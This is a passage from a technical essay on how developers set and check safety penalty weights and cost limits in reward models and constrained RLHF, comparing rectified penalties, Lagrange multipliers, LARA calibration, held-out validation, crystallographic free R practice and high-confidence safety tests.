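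Training also penalizes departures from the starting policy, and the theorem leaves out this penalty. A policy that meets the cost limit might have to move far from the starting policy, in which case the weight would need to be even larger to rule out policies that exceed the limit.

An average limit of 0.5 would also be very loose. A policy that gave clearly unsafe answers 45% of the time and perfectly safe ones otherwise would incur no penalty. In practice, training is probably stricter because it applies the penalty to each batch of answers separately. Suppose 30% of a policy's answers are unsafe, with a cost of 1, and the rest have a cost of 0. In batches of four, about one batch in twelve will contain at least three unsafe answers and trigger the penalty, even though the policy's average cost of 0.3 is well within the limit.

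#### How much the weight matters

Pandit and colleagues tried two other settings. With a weight that varied between 3 and 10 during training, about half of the previously unsafe answers to jailbreak prompts moved below the threshold. With a fixed weight of 30, all answers fell in the safe region, but many had low helpfulness scores. The researchers attribute the varying weight's weaker safety result to the instability of a changing weight. However, that weight was also much lower than 30, so the comparison can't show whether the instability or the lower weight was responsible.

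The loss of helpfulness at a weight of 30 is surprising because, in theory, once a rectified penalty is heavy enough to prevent violations, raising its weight further should change nothing. The batch effect may explain the loss, since unlucky batches keep triggering the penalty and a larger weight increases the effect of each one. Training may also not have reached the optimum. Either way, this test gives little support to the idea that any sufficiently large weight works.

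#### Which change made the difference

The most useful experiment in the paper combines each cost model with each training objective. Human evaluators judged the resulting policies on Pandit and colleagues' own prompts and on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark.

| Cost model | Training objective | Safe, own prompts (%) | Safe, JailbreakBench (%) | Safe and helpful, JailbreakBench (%) |
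|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | Lagrange multiplier | 64.0 | 57.0 | 47.0 |
| Dai and colleagues | Rectified penalty | 70.3 | 67.5 | 62.5 |
| Pandit and colleagues | Lagrange multiplier | 75.3 | 71.0 | 64.5 |
| Pandit and colleagues | Rectified penalty | 93.6 | 91.5 | 85.5 |

WildGuard, a safety classifier from another team, produced the same ranking on JailbreakBench, with scores from 53.0% to 93.5%. This agreement makes it less likely that the ranking came from evaluator bias towards the new method.

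With the older cost model, the rectified penalty produced 21 more safe answers than the multiplier on JailbreakBench, out of 200, and with the newer one it produced 41 more. Switching to the newer cost model had a somewhat larger effect, adding 28 safe answers under the multiplier and 48 under the penalty. These results suggest that a developer should check the cost model before spending much time on the weight.

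These results are weaker evidence that a rectified penalty is better than a multiplier. The two cost models use different scales, since the older model's costs have no upper or lower bound. A step size or a penalty weight of 20 may work well on one scale and poorly on the other. The multiplier might also have produced safer policies with a stricter limit. A fair comparison would vary the limit for both methods and plot safety against helpfulness.

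#### Comparisons with other policies

Human evaluators also compared the new policy with three others on 1,172 prompts. SACPO trains a policy directly on preference data in successive steps, and P-SACPO is a variant of it.

| Opponent | Helpfulness: wins / losses / ties | Harmlessness: wins / losses / ties |
|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues' method | 602 / 503 / 67 | 677 / 455 / 40 |
| SACPO | 695 / 461 / 16 | 554 / 509 / 109 |
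| P-SACPO | 432 / 258 / 482 | 127 / 97 / 948 |

The paper's abstract says that people preferred the new policy in about 60% of comparisons on both criteria, but against Dai and colleagues' method the figures are 54% for helpfulness and 59% for harmlessness, counting ties as half a win. On harmlessness, the new policy had 45 more wins than losses against SACPO in the 1,063 comparisons that weren't ties, a margin that could easily be chance. Almost all the harmlessness comparisons with P-SACPO were ties, so P-SACPO, which uses neither a multiplier nor a rectified penalty, was about as safe on these prompts.

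The difference in safety also depends strongly on the prompts. On 120 unseen jailbreak prompts, Pandit and colleagues counted 106 safe answers from their policy and 22 from Dai and colleagues'. They scored the answers with the same cost model they had used to train their policy, so this test could miss the errors that over-optimisation produces. On XSTest, which includes both harmful and harmless requests, human evaluators found a much smaller difference. The new policy correctly refused 191 of 200 harmful requests and answered 225 of 250 harmless ones, compared with 179 and 221 for the older policy. The new method's main advantage therefore seems to be on jailbreaks, which its cost model was specifically trained to recognise. It did not gain this advantage by refusing more harmless requests.

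### Setting the weight without training a policy

A developer can also apply a safety weight after training through best-of-N sampling, which means generating several answers and showing the user only the one with the best combined score. Pandit and colleagues used this method with their rectified penalty. If at least one candidate meets the cost limit, a large enough weight ensures that the chosen answer exceeds the limit by no more than a small tolerance. This guarantee applies to each answer rather than to an average, but it depends on the cost model being right. With ten candidates for each of 80 prompts, human evaluators judged 76 of the chosen answers safe when the candidates came from the new policy, and 49 when they came from Dai and colleagues' policy.

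Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, calculate the weight from a stated limit. Their method, LARA, leaves the language model unchanged and scores each candidate by

r − λc,

where r is the reward and c the cost. To find λ, they generate 20 answers to each of 2,000 calibration prompts and score them once. For any trial value of λ, they can then estimate the average cost of the best policy by giving each answer a weight proportional to e^((r − λc)/β). The average cost can only fall or stay the same as λ rises, so a binary search finds the smallest λ that meets the limit.

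Suppose the model gives two answers equally often. Answer A has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, while B has a reward of 0 and a cost of −1. The limit on the average cost is −0.5 and β is 1. With λ = 2, A's share falls to about 5% and the average cost is −0.91, which is lower than necessary. With λ = 1, A's share is 27% and the average cost is −0.46, which is slightly above the limit. The search between these values ends at a λ of about 1.05, where A's share is 25% and the average cost is −0.5.

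Chittepu and colleagues repeat the search on 10,000 random resamples of the calibration prompts, which takes about two minutes, and choose a value near the top of the resulting range. This allows for sampling error in the prompts, but it can't fully protect against new prompts that differ from the calibration set.

The paper also proves a bound on the error in λ, but it is far too loose to explain why the method works. If rewards, costs and λ are all at most 1 and β is 1, one term of the bound on the estimated average cost is about 345 with 20 answers per prompt, although the cost can only be between −1 and 1. Reducing that term to 1 would require more than two million answers per prompt.

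#### A small change in the limit, a large change in the weight

Chittepu and colleagues varied the limit for Llama-3.2-3B, choosing the best of 20 answers each time.

| Limit on average cost | Calculated weight | Average cost reached |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0.00 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
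| −5.00 | None | Not achievable |

The chosen answers met every achievable limit, mostly with a small margin. The weight each limit requires is much harder to predict. Tightening the limit from −3.75 to −4.00 raised the required weight by 0.34, while tightening it from −4.25 to −4.50 multiplied the weight by ten. Raising the weight from 0.61 to 1.66 would lower the average cost by about 0.25, but raising it from 1.66 to 17.37 would lower the cost by only another 0.14, because hardly any safer answers remain among the 20 candidates. A rapidly rising weight is therefore a useful warning that the limit may be unachievable without changing the model.

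However, the numbers have no absolute meaning because, according to the paper, the cost model was trained only on comparisons, without the safety labels that would fix its zero point. Chittepu and colleagues used a limit of −4 for Llama and +0.8 for Qwen-2.5-3B because the unmodified Llama already had low costs. An outsider could not tell from these limits which system was safer, so the limits don't provide the public commitment that Ramirez and colleagues want from a constraint.

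#### How it compares with training

On 1,024 test prompts, scored with reward and cost models from Dai and colleagues' project, LARA with best-of-N did best among the methods that leave the Llama model unchanged. It was about as harmless as SafeDPO, which trains the policy directly on preference data, and more helpful. Without a safety weight the answers were highly harmful, and raising the weight from 0.6 to 2.0 reduced helpfulness with little gain in safety. Dai and colleagues' method still gave the best overall balance of helpfulness and harmlessness. This is plausible because best-of-N can only choose among answers the original model already produces, whereas training can make better answers more likely.

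A second judge, GPT-4o-mini, also ranked Dai and colleagues' method first, but its judgments differed little between best-of-N answers chosen with and without the safety weight. Chittepu and colleagues explain that this judge tends to conflate helpfulness and harmlessness. Its ratings for the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models. They recommend relying on those models instead.

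Their explanation is reasonable but incomplete. The same judge can detect some differences in safety, because it found that harmlessness rose with the weight for methods that steer the model word by word. The change in best-of-N answers may have been smaller to an outside reader than to a cost model built from similar data. Human ratings of the same answers would settle the question. Until then, the calibration results show only that LARA controls the cost model's score, not that it controls harm. GPT-4's judgment of the seven fixed weights calls for similar caution, at least where the policies were close.

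### What the developer has to choose

All of these methods still require judgement. They differ in what the developer has to choose and in what happens if the choice is poor.

| Method | Developer chooses | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight | Weight on the cost | One goal dominates: five of the seven weights tested by Dai and colleagues did this |
| Lagrange multiplier | Cost limit, starting weight, step size | A loose limit or unstable updates |
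| Reward cap | Target score for each reward, located with an outside judge | A target that is out of date or wrong for combined rewards |
| Rectified penalty | Cost limit and weight | Unsafe answers at low weights, lost helpfulness at high ones |
| LARA | Cost limit, β, number of candidates | A limit that the unmodified model can't reach |

The evidence on sensitivity is uneven. Dai and colleagues varied the fixed weight by a factor of 10,000 but did not similarly sweep the limit for their multiplier. The multiplier therefore looks less sensitive partly because nobody tested it the same way. Pandit and colleagues varied the weight but not the limit. Only Chittepu and colleagues report a sweep of the limit, and they did so without training a policy, which avoids the oscillations that can affect a multiplier.

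A limit is still easier to work with than a weight. In the LARA experiment, tightening the limit in steps of 0.25 lowered the average cost by nearly equal amounts until the last step, while the weight had to grow by larger and larger amounts.

Limits and weights both depend on the scale of the cost model. If a new version doubles every cost, the developer has to halve the weight or double the limit to get the same policy. Her safety requirement, such as at most 1% unsafe answers, does not depend on that scale, but none of these methods takes it as an input. Dai and colleagues set a limit of −3 and obtained 2.45% harmful answers, a rate they could not have calculated from the limit. A developer therefore has to train or calibrate at a chosen limit, have independent judges label the answers, and adjust the limit if too many are unsafe.

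## Held-out data: choosing the weight

A developer who adds a penalty to the reward model's loss usually has to choose its weight before she trains a policy, relying mainly on held-out data. What to measure on that data depends on the penalty's purpose. Held-out preference loss is suitable if the penalty expresses a belief about judges, but if it enforces a safety requirement, she needs a second measurement as well.

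### A rule against overfitting

Christiano and colleagues adjusted the weight of their L2 penalty to keep the held-out loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. They trained several reward models, each on comparisons drawn at random with replacement, and held out 1/e of the comparisons (about 37%), probably because such a draw misses about that fraction of the data. A network that memorises its training comparisons has a much higher loss on new ones, so the penalty should be heavier if the ratio is above 1.5. A ratio below 1.1 suggests that a lighter penalty would let the network learn more.

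Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, automated the rule for nine video games. The weight started at 0.0001. At each training step, it rose by 0.1% if the held-out loss was more than 50% above the training loss, and fell by 0.1% if the held-out loss was less than 10% above it. At that rate, the weight takes about 690 steps to double and can change about 500-fold in the 6,250 steps that the reward model trained for after each round of policy training, so the starting value hardly matters.

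The ratio is a rough measure because no model can remove all of the loss. When an annotator calls two clips equal, the loss on that pair is at least 0.693, and Ibarz and colleagues note that games with rare rewards produce many such ties. Suppose ties set a floor of 0.60 on the average loss, and the training and held-out losses are 0.62 and 0.68. The ratio is just under 1.10, so the rule lowers the weight, even though the held-out loss is four times as far above the floor as the training loss. With no ties and losses of 0.02 and 0.08, the ratio would be 4 and the rule would raise the weight. Disagreement between judges also raises the floor, so a developer whose judges often disagree would need thresholds closer to 1.

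The rule controls whether the model learns the judges' general preferences or memorises particular verdicts, but not whether those preferences are the right ones. In three of the games, the rewards that Ibarz and colleagues learned from people did not match the game's own score. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the annotator tried to discourage deaths, which the game does not punish, and the policy became passive. In *Pong* and *Breakout*, the annotator cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points. Adaptive regularisation could not have corrected these mismatches, because the held-out comparisons reflected the same priorities.

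The rule could do harm if applied to a safety penalty. Suppose the penalty raises the training loss from 0.50 to 0.60 and the held-out loss from 0.56 to 0.65. The ratio of held-out to training loss then falls from 1.12 to 1.08, so the rule lowers the penalty's weight, no matter how high unsafe answers still score.

### Why preference loss cannot choose a safety weight

Picking the weight with the lowest held-out preference loss is simpler, but it is circular for a safety requirement. That loss measures how well the model predicts the judges, and the developer added the penalty because she does not want to follow the judges on this point.

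Suppose 1% of the comparisons pair a refusal with a useful but unsafe answer, and judges prefer the unsafe answer 60% of the time. The loss on these comparisons is lowest, at 0.673, when the model predicts 60%. A penalty that lowers the prediction to 20% raises the loss on them to 1.055. A developer who chose the weight by preference loss would reject that weight and any other that moves the prediction below 60%. But the average loss over all comparisons rises by only 0.004, so chance differences between training runs could hide the increase, and her choice would be arbitrary.

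A safety penalty can lower the held-out preference loss when the judges agree with the safety requirement but the training data contain too few examples for the network to learn their preference. If judges preferred the refusal 90% of the time and the network predicted 70%, a penalty that raised the prediction to 90% would lower the loss. Raising it further would increase the loss, whether or not the unsafe answers met the developer's limit at 90%.

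Mu and colleagues could reasonably choose their weight decay by the error rate on rankings, because their written safety policy determined those rankings. When the rankings come from human verdicts instead, a developer has to measure safety separately.

### Measuring fit and violations separately

The following procedure uses two held-out measures:

1. Before training, state the constraint level, for example that at most 1% of unsafe answers may score above zero. Also state the highest acceptable preference loss.
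2. Train the reward model without the penalty, then at several weights, each about three times the one before.
3. For each model, measure the preference loss on held-out comparisons, leaving out the penalty. Measure the violation rate on held-out answers that people have labelled unsafe.
4. Take the smallest weight that meets the constraint level, and check that its preference loss is acceptable.

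The unsafe answers need to be collected separately, because ordinary comparisons contain so few of them. Their labels should come from a different source than the training labels. If one classifier supplies both sets of labels, its mistakes will not show up as violations.

The numbers in this table are invented. In both cases the developer accepts a violation rate of at most 1% and a preference loss of at most 0.600.

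| Weight | Case 1: preference loss | Case 1: violations (%) | Case 2: preference loss | Case 2: violations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.580 | 14.0 | 0.580 | 22.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.579 | 6.1 | 0.584 | 15.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.582 | 2.4 | 0.593 | 8.2 |
| 1 | 0.588 | 0.8 | 0.612 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 0.611 | 0.3 | 0.648 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0.655 | 0.1 | 0.702 | 0.3 |

In case 1, the procedure selects a weight of 1. Selecting by preference loss alone would have given a weight of 0.1, which leaves six times as many violations as the limit allows. A weight of 3 reduces violations further than required but raises preference loss by another 0.023. The developer could try weights between 0.3 and 1, but they would lower preference loss by at most 0.006. A measured violation rate of 0.8% also does not prove that the true rate is below 1%. How strongly it supports that conclusion depends on how many answers she tested.

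In case 2, no weight meets both limits. The preference loss is acceptable only at weights up to 0.3, and the violation rate only at weights of 3 or more. At a weight of 10, the loss exceeds 0.693, so the model predicts the judges' preferences worse than one that gives every answer the same score.

The next step in case 2 is to find out which comparisons account for the lost fit. At a weight of 3, the loss has risen by 0.068. Suppose a tenth of the comparisons involve safety, and the loss on the other nine tenths has risen by only 0.004. The loss on the safety comparisons must have risen by about 0.64, which means the judges disagree with the requirement. The developer expected to overrule them on safety, so she can reasonably apply her ceiling to the other comparisons only and accept the weight of 3.

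If the held-out loss has risen as much on comparisons unrelated to safety as on those that involve it, the penalty is distorting the model. The developer could then add labelled harmless answers that resemble the unsafe ones, or move the safety requirement to a separate cost model. She could also raise the permitted violation rate, as long as she discloses the change.

#### Why the smallest weight

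If training found the exact minimum each time, a larger weight could never increase the penalty on the training data. Let f₁ and g₁ be the preference loss and penalty of the best model at weight c₁, and f₂ and g₂ those of the best model at a larger weight c₂. Each model is at least as good as the other at its own weight, so

f₁ + c₁g₁ ≤ f₂ + c₁g₂ and f₂ + c₂g₂ ≤ f₁ + c₂g₁.

Adding the inequalities and cancelling f₁ and f₂ gives (c₂ − c₁)(g₂ − g₁) ≤ 0, so g₂ is no larger than g₁. The first inequality then implies that f₂ is no smaller than f₁. So once the model meets the limit, increasing the weight further cannot improve the fit to the training data.

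The argument does not require convexity, although in a non-convex problem the penalty may jump from well above the limit to well below it. The argument also does not cover held-out violations, and real training stops short of the exact minimum, so the violation rate may rise between two neighbouring weights. If it does, the developer should repeat those runs with new random seeds before trusting the lower figure.

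#### Separating shrunken gaps from wrong rankings

A penalty can raise the preference loss merely by shrinking all the score gaps. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, point out a related difficulty. Multiplying the rewards by a constant changes how confident the predicted preferences are, but it also changes any other term in the loss. They suggest a temperature T for such cases:

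P(A preferred to B) = σ((r(A) − r(B)) / T).

A developer can use the same temperature, T, as a diagnostic. She fits T for each model on part of the held-out comparisons, then measures the loss on the rest. If a penalty has halved every gap, a T of 0.5 restores the original predictions and the extra loss disappears. Any extra loss that remains comes from changes in the relative sizes or the order of the gaps, which rescaling can't fix. She should also report the loss without the temperature, because policy training uses the unscaled scores.

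### Older methods for the same problem

Statisticians and applied mathematicians were choosing penalty weights long before reward models existed. Four of their methods are in common use, and all four use the data to set the weight.

**Cross-validation** divides the data into k parts, called folds. For each weight c, it trains k models, each on all folds but one, and averages their losses on the folds they did not see:

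CV(c) = (1/k) × Σⱼ (loss on fold j of the model trained without fold j).

The chosen weight is the one with the lowest average held-out loss. Every comparison serves once as test data, which helps when data are scarce. Knox and colleagues used ten folds on 1,812 human preferences about short routes for a simulated delivery van. They already knew the rewards, so they had to fit only the scale. They compared the usual assumption, that people prefer the route with the higher total reward, with the assumption that people prefer the route whose decisions are closer to the best possible. The average held-out loss was 0.62 for the usual assumption and 0.57 for the alternative, against 0.69 for guessing.

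For a large reward model, ten folds and six weights would require sixty training runs, so most developers will prefer a single held-out set. Either way, all comparisons for the same prompt belong on the same side of the split between training and test data. Otherwise, an answer in a test pair may also appear in the training data.

**The discrepancy principle** starts from the noise in the data. If the recorded values contain errors of known size δ, a model has no reason to fit them more closely than that. The rule is to take the largest weight for which

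misfit ≤ τ × δ,

where τ is 1 or slightly more. For preference data, the counterpart of δ is the loss that would remain if every predicted probability were correct. Dai and colleagues' crowdworkers agreed on 66.53% of safety comparisons. If that is the chance that two workers give the same verdict, and every pair is equally hard, about 79% of workers prefer the more popular answer in each pair. The remaining loss is then 0.52. If some pairs are obvious and the rest are coin tosses, it is about 0.46. A training loss well below this range means that the network has memorised verdicts, and the developer can raise the weight until the loss returns to it.

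This gives the heaviest penalty compatible with the data, whereas the two-measure procedure selects the lightest one that meets the safety limit. The principle can therefore provide a justified ceiling for the preference loss in step 1. However, it requires repeated judgements of the same pairs, and most preference data sets have only one judgement per pair.

**The L-curve** is a plot of the logarithm of the penalty against the logarithm of the misfit, with one point for each weight. In many problems it looks like the letter L. Along the vertical arm, raising the weight reduces the penalty at almost no cost in fit. Along the horizontal arm, the fit gets worse with little reduction in the penalty. The method picks the corner, where the curvature

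κ = |x′y″ − y′x″| / (x′² + y′²)^(3/2)

is greatest. Here x is the log misfit, y the log penalty, and the primes denote derivatives with respect to the log of the weight. No estimate of the noise is necessary, but preference data may not produce a clear corner. In case 1 of the invented table, the violation rate falls 140-fold while the preference loss rises by only 13%. With violations standing in for the penalty, the log-log curve would be close to a vertical line. A corner, where there is one, also has no connection with the constraint level. It marks a good exchange rate between fit and penalty, and the violation rate there could be 0.1% or 10%.

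**Bayesian evidence** treats the weight as part of the prior belief, and asks how probable the recorded verdicts were under that prior:

P(data given c) = ∫ P(data given scores) × P(scores given c) d(scores).

The best weight is the one that gives the data the highest probability. A very heavy penalty rules out the scores that explain the data, while a very light one spreads probability over many extreme scores, most of which predict the data badly.

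Glickman's artificial wins make the integral easy to calculate for one pair. If A has won 8 times and B twice, adding δ artificial wins to each side gives evidence of B(8 + δ, 2 + δ) / B(δ, δ), where B(·, ·) is the beta function. The evidence is 0.00164 for δ = 0.5, 0.00202 for δ = 1 and 0.00179 for δ = 5, and it falls towards 0.00098 as δ grows. It peaks at 0.00211 when δ is about 1.65. At that value, the predicted preference for A is 73%, compared with the recorded 80%.

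With only one verdict, the same formula gives δ / 2δ, or one half, for every δ. A single comparison of a pair therefore carries no information about the right weight for that pair's gap. The evidence can still distinguish between weights in a reward model whose parameters serve many pairs, but the integral then runs over billions of parameters. The usual shortcut, the Laplace approximation, replaces it with a formula based on the best-fitting parameters θ:

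log evidence ≈ log P(data given θ) + log P(θ given c) + (k/2) log 2π − ½ log det H,

where k is the number of parameters and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the penalised loss, summed over the data. Computing the determinant exactly is out of reach for a large network, so developers need a further approximation.

None of the four methods can choose a safety weight by itself. Cross-validation and Bayesian evidence assess how well a penalty helps predict judges' choices, the discrepancy principle depends on how much judges disagree, and the L-curve provides no limit. These methods suit penalties such as the squared-score penalty, where the developer wants to add only a prior belief about judges.

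### A precedent from crystallography

Crystallographers have decades of experience with penalties that carry prior knowledge. To find the structure of a protein, they pass X-rays through a crystal of it and measure the diffracted beams, called reflections. These data are often too limited to determine the position of every atom. Refinement programs therefore minimise

w × misfit to the reflections + restraints,

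where the restraints penalise departures from known chemistry, such as bond lengths, bond angles and the flatness of certain groups of atoms. Afonine, Grosse-Kunstleve and colleagues (2012), in *Towards automated crystallographic structure refinement with phenix.refine*, describe the restraints as prior knowledge that helps make up for insufficient data. Here w multiplies the data term, so a larger w means relatively weaker restraints.

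#### The free R-factor

The traditional measure of fit is the R-factor,

R = Σ |F_obs − F_calc| / Σ F_obs,

where F_obs is the measured amplitude of a reflection and F_calc is the amplitude that the model predicts. Brünger (1992), in *Free R value*, warned that even with restraints, an incorrect model could reach a fairly good R. He proposed calculating the same quantity on reflections left out of the refinement, which gives the free R-factor.

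A small invented example shows how this exposes a wrong weight. Suppose three reflections used in refinement have amplitudes of 100, 60 and 40, and a fourth, left out, has an amplitude of 50. With weak restraints, the model predicts 98, 61 and 41 for the first three and 70 for the fourth. R is 4/200, or 0.02, and the free R is 20/50, or 0.40. With stronger restraints, it predicts 95, 63, 44 and 55. R rises to 0.06, but the free R falls to 0.10. A crystallographer going by R alone would have weakened the restraints, even though the free R shows that the stronger ones give a better model. Real test sets are much larger, typically about 2,000 reflections according to *Macromolecular structure determination using X-rays, neutrons and electrons*.

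In *On vital aid*, Kleywegt (2009) distinguishes between weak and strong tests of a model, a distinction that applies equally well to reward models. A weak test checks the model against the data and restraints used to build it, so passing mainly shows that the fitting worked. A strong test uses information that played no part in the fitting. To show how weak the first kind is, he cites a protein model that researchers had deliberately traced backwards through the data. Refinement still gave it respectable values for the ordinary R and the bond lengths. For a reward model, the equivalent weak test is checking for a low loss and a small penalty on the training answers.

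#### How crystallographers search for a weight

By default, the program that Afonine and colleagues describe estimates the weight automatically. When the estimate works badly, the program can try a series of weights and choose the one with the lowest free R among those that keep the geometry within a preset range. This closely resembles the two-measure procedure, with geometry in place of the violation rate. In case 1 of the invented table, choosing the weight with the lowest preference loss among those that meet the limit would also give 1.

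Searching for a weight may achieve little. *Automated refinement of macromolecular structures at low resolution using prior information* reports a search that started with the automatic setting, then tried weights from 0.005 to 0.1 in steps of 0.005. The search improved the best free R for only 20% of the test structures, by an average of 0.26%. By comparison, *Validation of experimental charge-density refinement strategies* gives the standard error of a free R as about R_free / √(2n) for n test reflections, which is about 0.47% for a free R of 30% on 2,000 reflections. Comparing weights on the same reflections is more precise than this suggests, but a developer can still expect several neighbouring weights to be hard to tell apart.

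Crystallographers also learned to check that held-out data really were held out. *PDB_REDO*, a project that re-refines published structures, rejects test sets with fewer than 500 reflections or more than a quarter of the data. It treats a test set as biased if the free R is lower than the ordinary R, or suspiciously close to it, because the reflections may have been used in an earlier refinement. The same sign would be worth looking for in a reward model, especially because developers often start from an existing model that may have been trained on the same public comparisons.

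Using held-out data to choose among many results makes it a less reliable measure of the chosen one. *Modeling a unit cell* reports running a rival program with 32 combinations of settings on each structure and keeping the result with the lowest free R. This gave the rival a fair chance, but the lowest of 32 noisy values tends to understate the error slightly. A developer who tries many weights needs another untouched set to measure the one she chooses.

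#### Where the comparison breaks down

The chemical restraints are approximately true of the molecule in the crystal, so strengthening them moderately tends to improve predictions for unseen reflections, and the free R can be used to detect when they are too strong. A safety requirement, however, does not have to match the judges' preferences. The precedent therefore supports using held-out loss to choose the weight of a penalty that expresses a belief, but for a safety penalty it supports using held-out loss only together with a separate limit.

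Some crystallographers now rely mainly on the separate limit to prevent overfitting. *Free kick instead of cross-validation in maximum-likelihood refinement of macromolecular crystal structures* argues that researchers already scale the data term to reach a target for the geometry, which makes severe overfitting "no longer really possible". According to the paper, test sets have shrunk from 10% or more of the data to 5% or less. Its argument about overfitting depends on reliable targets for bond lengths and angles from small molecules. Developers have no comparable measurements of what score an unsafe answer should have, so they have more reason to keep a large held-out set.

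### What tuning costs

Each weight tried in a search requires a training run, and the first guess is unlikely to be right. Ramirez and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They required that at most 50% of the network's connections be active, and used a fixed penalty to discourage active connections. To find the penalty's weight, they started with two extreme values and repeatedly tried the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, a method called bisection.

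| Run | Weight | Active connections (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 84.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 25.3 |
| 3 | 0.032 | 68.1 |
| 4 | 0.178 | 54.2 |
| 5 | 0.422 | 39.0 |
| 6 | 0.274 | 46.9 |
| 7 | 0.221 | 50.5 |

They stopped after seven runs because the result was within one percentage point of 50%. Citing earlier work, they say a constrained method can solve the same problem in a single run. In their timing test on a sparsity task, the median run took 8.17 minutes with a fixed penalty and 8.30 minutes with a multiplier. At those speeds, seven penalised runs take about 57 minutes.

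A developer who only needs to stay under a limit would need fewer runs than this experiment used. The second run already met the requirement, as did the fifth and sixth, while the final result of 50.5% is slightly over. Ramirez and colleagues continued because removing too many connections can reduce accuracy. In this test, however, training accuracy was at least 99.96% in every run, so landing close to 50% brought no measurable benefit. Too strong a penalty would probably do more harm to a reward model's fit, because the penalty competes with the preference data. But a developer with a strict safety limit should still stop the bisection at a run that meets the limit, even if a run that exceeds it is closer.

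Their other tuning experiment is the classification task with the 70% target, where a fixed weight of 1 fell short and the next value, 2.15, overshot. They tried the 20 values on their grid both as fixed weights and as step sizes for a multiplier. None of the fixed weights came within a percentage point of the target, but fifteen of the step sizes did. The other five step sizes were the smallest, including zero, and the multiplier grew too slowly to reach its final value in time.

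Accuracy was 84% in the multiplier runs that hit the target, but 74% at a fixed weight of 2.15 and 50% at 4.6, both of which missed it. An accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing between two equally common classes. A grid that roughly doubles the weight at each step can therefore go from a penalty that is ineffective to one that severely reduces accuracy.

Large reward models take much longer to train than these networks, so searching for the weight on a smaller problem would save time. The program in *Real-space refinement in PHENIX for cryo-EM and crystallography* tests weights on short, randomly chosen pieces of a structure and averages the best weights, which usually takes less than a minute. The equivalent for a reward model would be to search with a smaller network or a fraction of the comparisons. This can narrow the range of weights, but Ramirez and colleagues warn that weights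 rarely transfer between problems.

A multiplier could also replace most of the search in the two-measure procedure. In Ramirez and colleagues' timing tests, it added 5.2% to the training time for the classification task and 1.6% for the sparsity task. The developer would train once with the constraint level as the limit, then measure violations and preference loss on held-out data. If the violation rate were too high, she would tighten the training limit and run again. In case 2 of the invented table, the multiplier would settle between 1 and 3, and the preference loss would still be above 0.600. She would find the same conflict between the judges and the requirement, but after one or two runs instead of six.

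## Statistical tests and benchmarks: checking a chosen weight

After choosing a penalty weight, a developer has to check that the model meets its safety limit on new data and that the penalty has not damaged the model's fit to the judges' preferences. These checks need separate scores, because a reward model with a very heavy penalty could pass any safety test and still be useless for ranking ordinary answers.

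### How many answers a safety test needs

Suppose a developer tests her reward model on 3,000 unsafe answers and none of them scores above zero. The true violation rate could still be positive. If it were p, the chance of finding no violations in n independent answers would be (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is roughly 3/n. With 3,000 answers it is about 0.1%, and with 300 it is about 1%. Statisticians call this a 95% upper confidence bound. If the true rate were any higher, a clean result would occur less than 5% of the time.

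A test that finds some violations needs many more answers to show that a model meets its limit. In the first invented case of the two-measure procedure, the selected weight had a violation rate of 0.8% against a limit of 1%. If that came from 8 violations in 1,000 answers, the upper bound on the true rate is about 1.4%, so the test does not establish that the model meets its limit. At the same measured rate, the test would need about 7,000 answers to bring the bound below 1%.

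The calculation assumes that the answers are independent. If the 3,000 answers come from 300 prompts, with ten answers per prompt, and the reward model tends to get all ten right or all ten wrong, they carry little more information than 300 answers, and the bound could be close to 1%. The sample also contains only answers that labellers recognised as unsafe, and the reward model may well do worse on the subtler ones they missed.

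### High-confidence RLHF

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, build a confidence bound into the training of a policy. Their method, HC-RLHF, extends the one by Dai and colleagues. The developer states a limit τ on the average cost and a probability δ of wrongly releasing a policy that exceeds it, which the researchers set to 10%. The method then has four steps:

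1. Divide the prompts into a training set and a safety set. One experiment used 72,000 prompts for training and 4,000 for safety.
2. Train the policy for helpfulness under a cautious limit: the average cost plus K times the standard deviation of the costs must not exceed τ. A Lagrange multiplier enforces this.
3. Generate answers to the safety prompts with the finished policy, score them with the cost model, and calculate the upper bound, mean + t × (standard deviation) / √m. Here m is the number of answers, and t is about 1.28 for a δ of 10%.
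4. Return the policy if the bound is at or below τ. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

Suppose the limit is zero and the 4,000 costs have a standard deviation of 5. The bound is then 0.10 above the measured average. A policy with an average cost of −0.20 passes, while one with an average of −0.05 fails, although its measured average is below the limit. (The paper's pseudocode compares the bound on the cost with zero instead of τ, which is correct only when the limit is zero.)

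The limit in training is stricter because training evaluates many versions of the policy on the same prompts, and one of them may appear to meet the limit by chance. The formula for the safety margin is

K = 4t/√B + 2t/√m,

where B is the batch size and t depends slightly on the sample size. The researchers chose the factors 4 and 2 by experiment. If B is 32, the number of answers that each of their four processors handled at a time, K is about 0.97. With a standard deviation of 5, the policy then has to train to an average cost almost 5 below the limit, although the final test requires a margin of only 0.10. Most of this caution comes from the chosen factors and the small batches, and very little from the size of the safety set.

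#### What the guarantee covers

Under the theorem, the probability that the method returns a policy whose true average cost exceeds τ is at most δ. This error can happen only if the calculated bound falls below the true average, which a valid bound does at most 10% of the time.

The 90% guarantee covers all runs, including those that return no policy, so a returned policy may have less than a 90% chance of meeting the limit. If training always produced policies slightly above the limit, up to 10% of them would pass the test by luck, and every returned policy would be unsafe. The theorem would still hold, because the other runs would end in "No Solution Found", which counts as safe. Chittepu and colleagues let the developer decide what to do after that result, and she may go back to the base model. But the base model has not passed the test either, so she needs separate evidence that it is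 safe.

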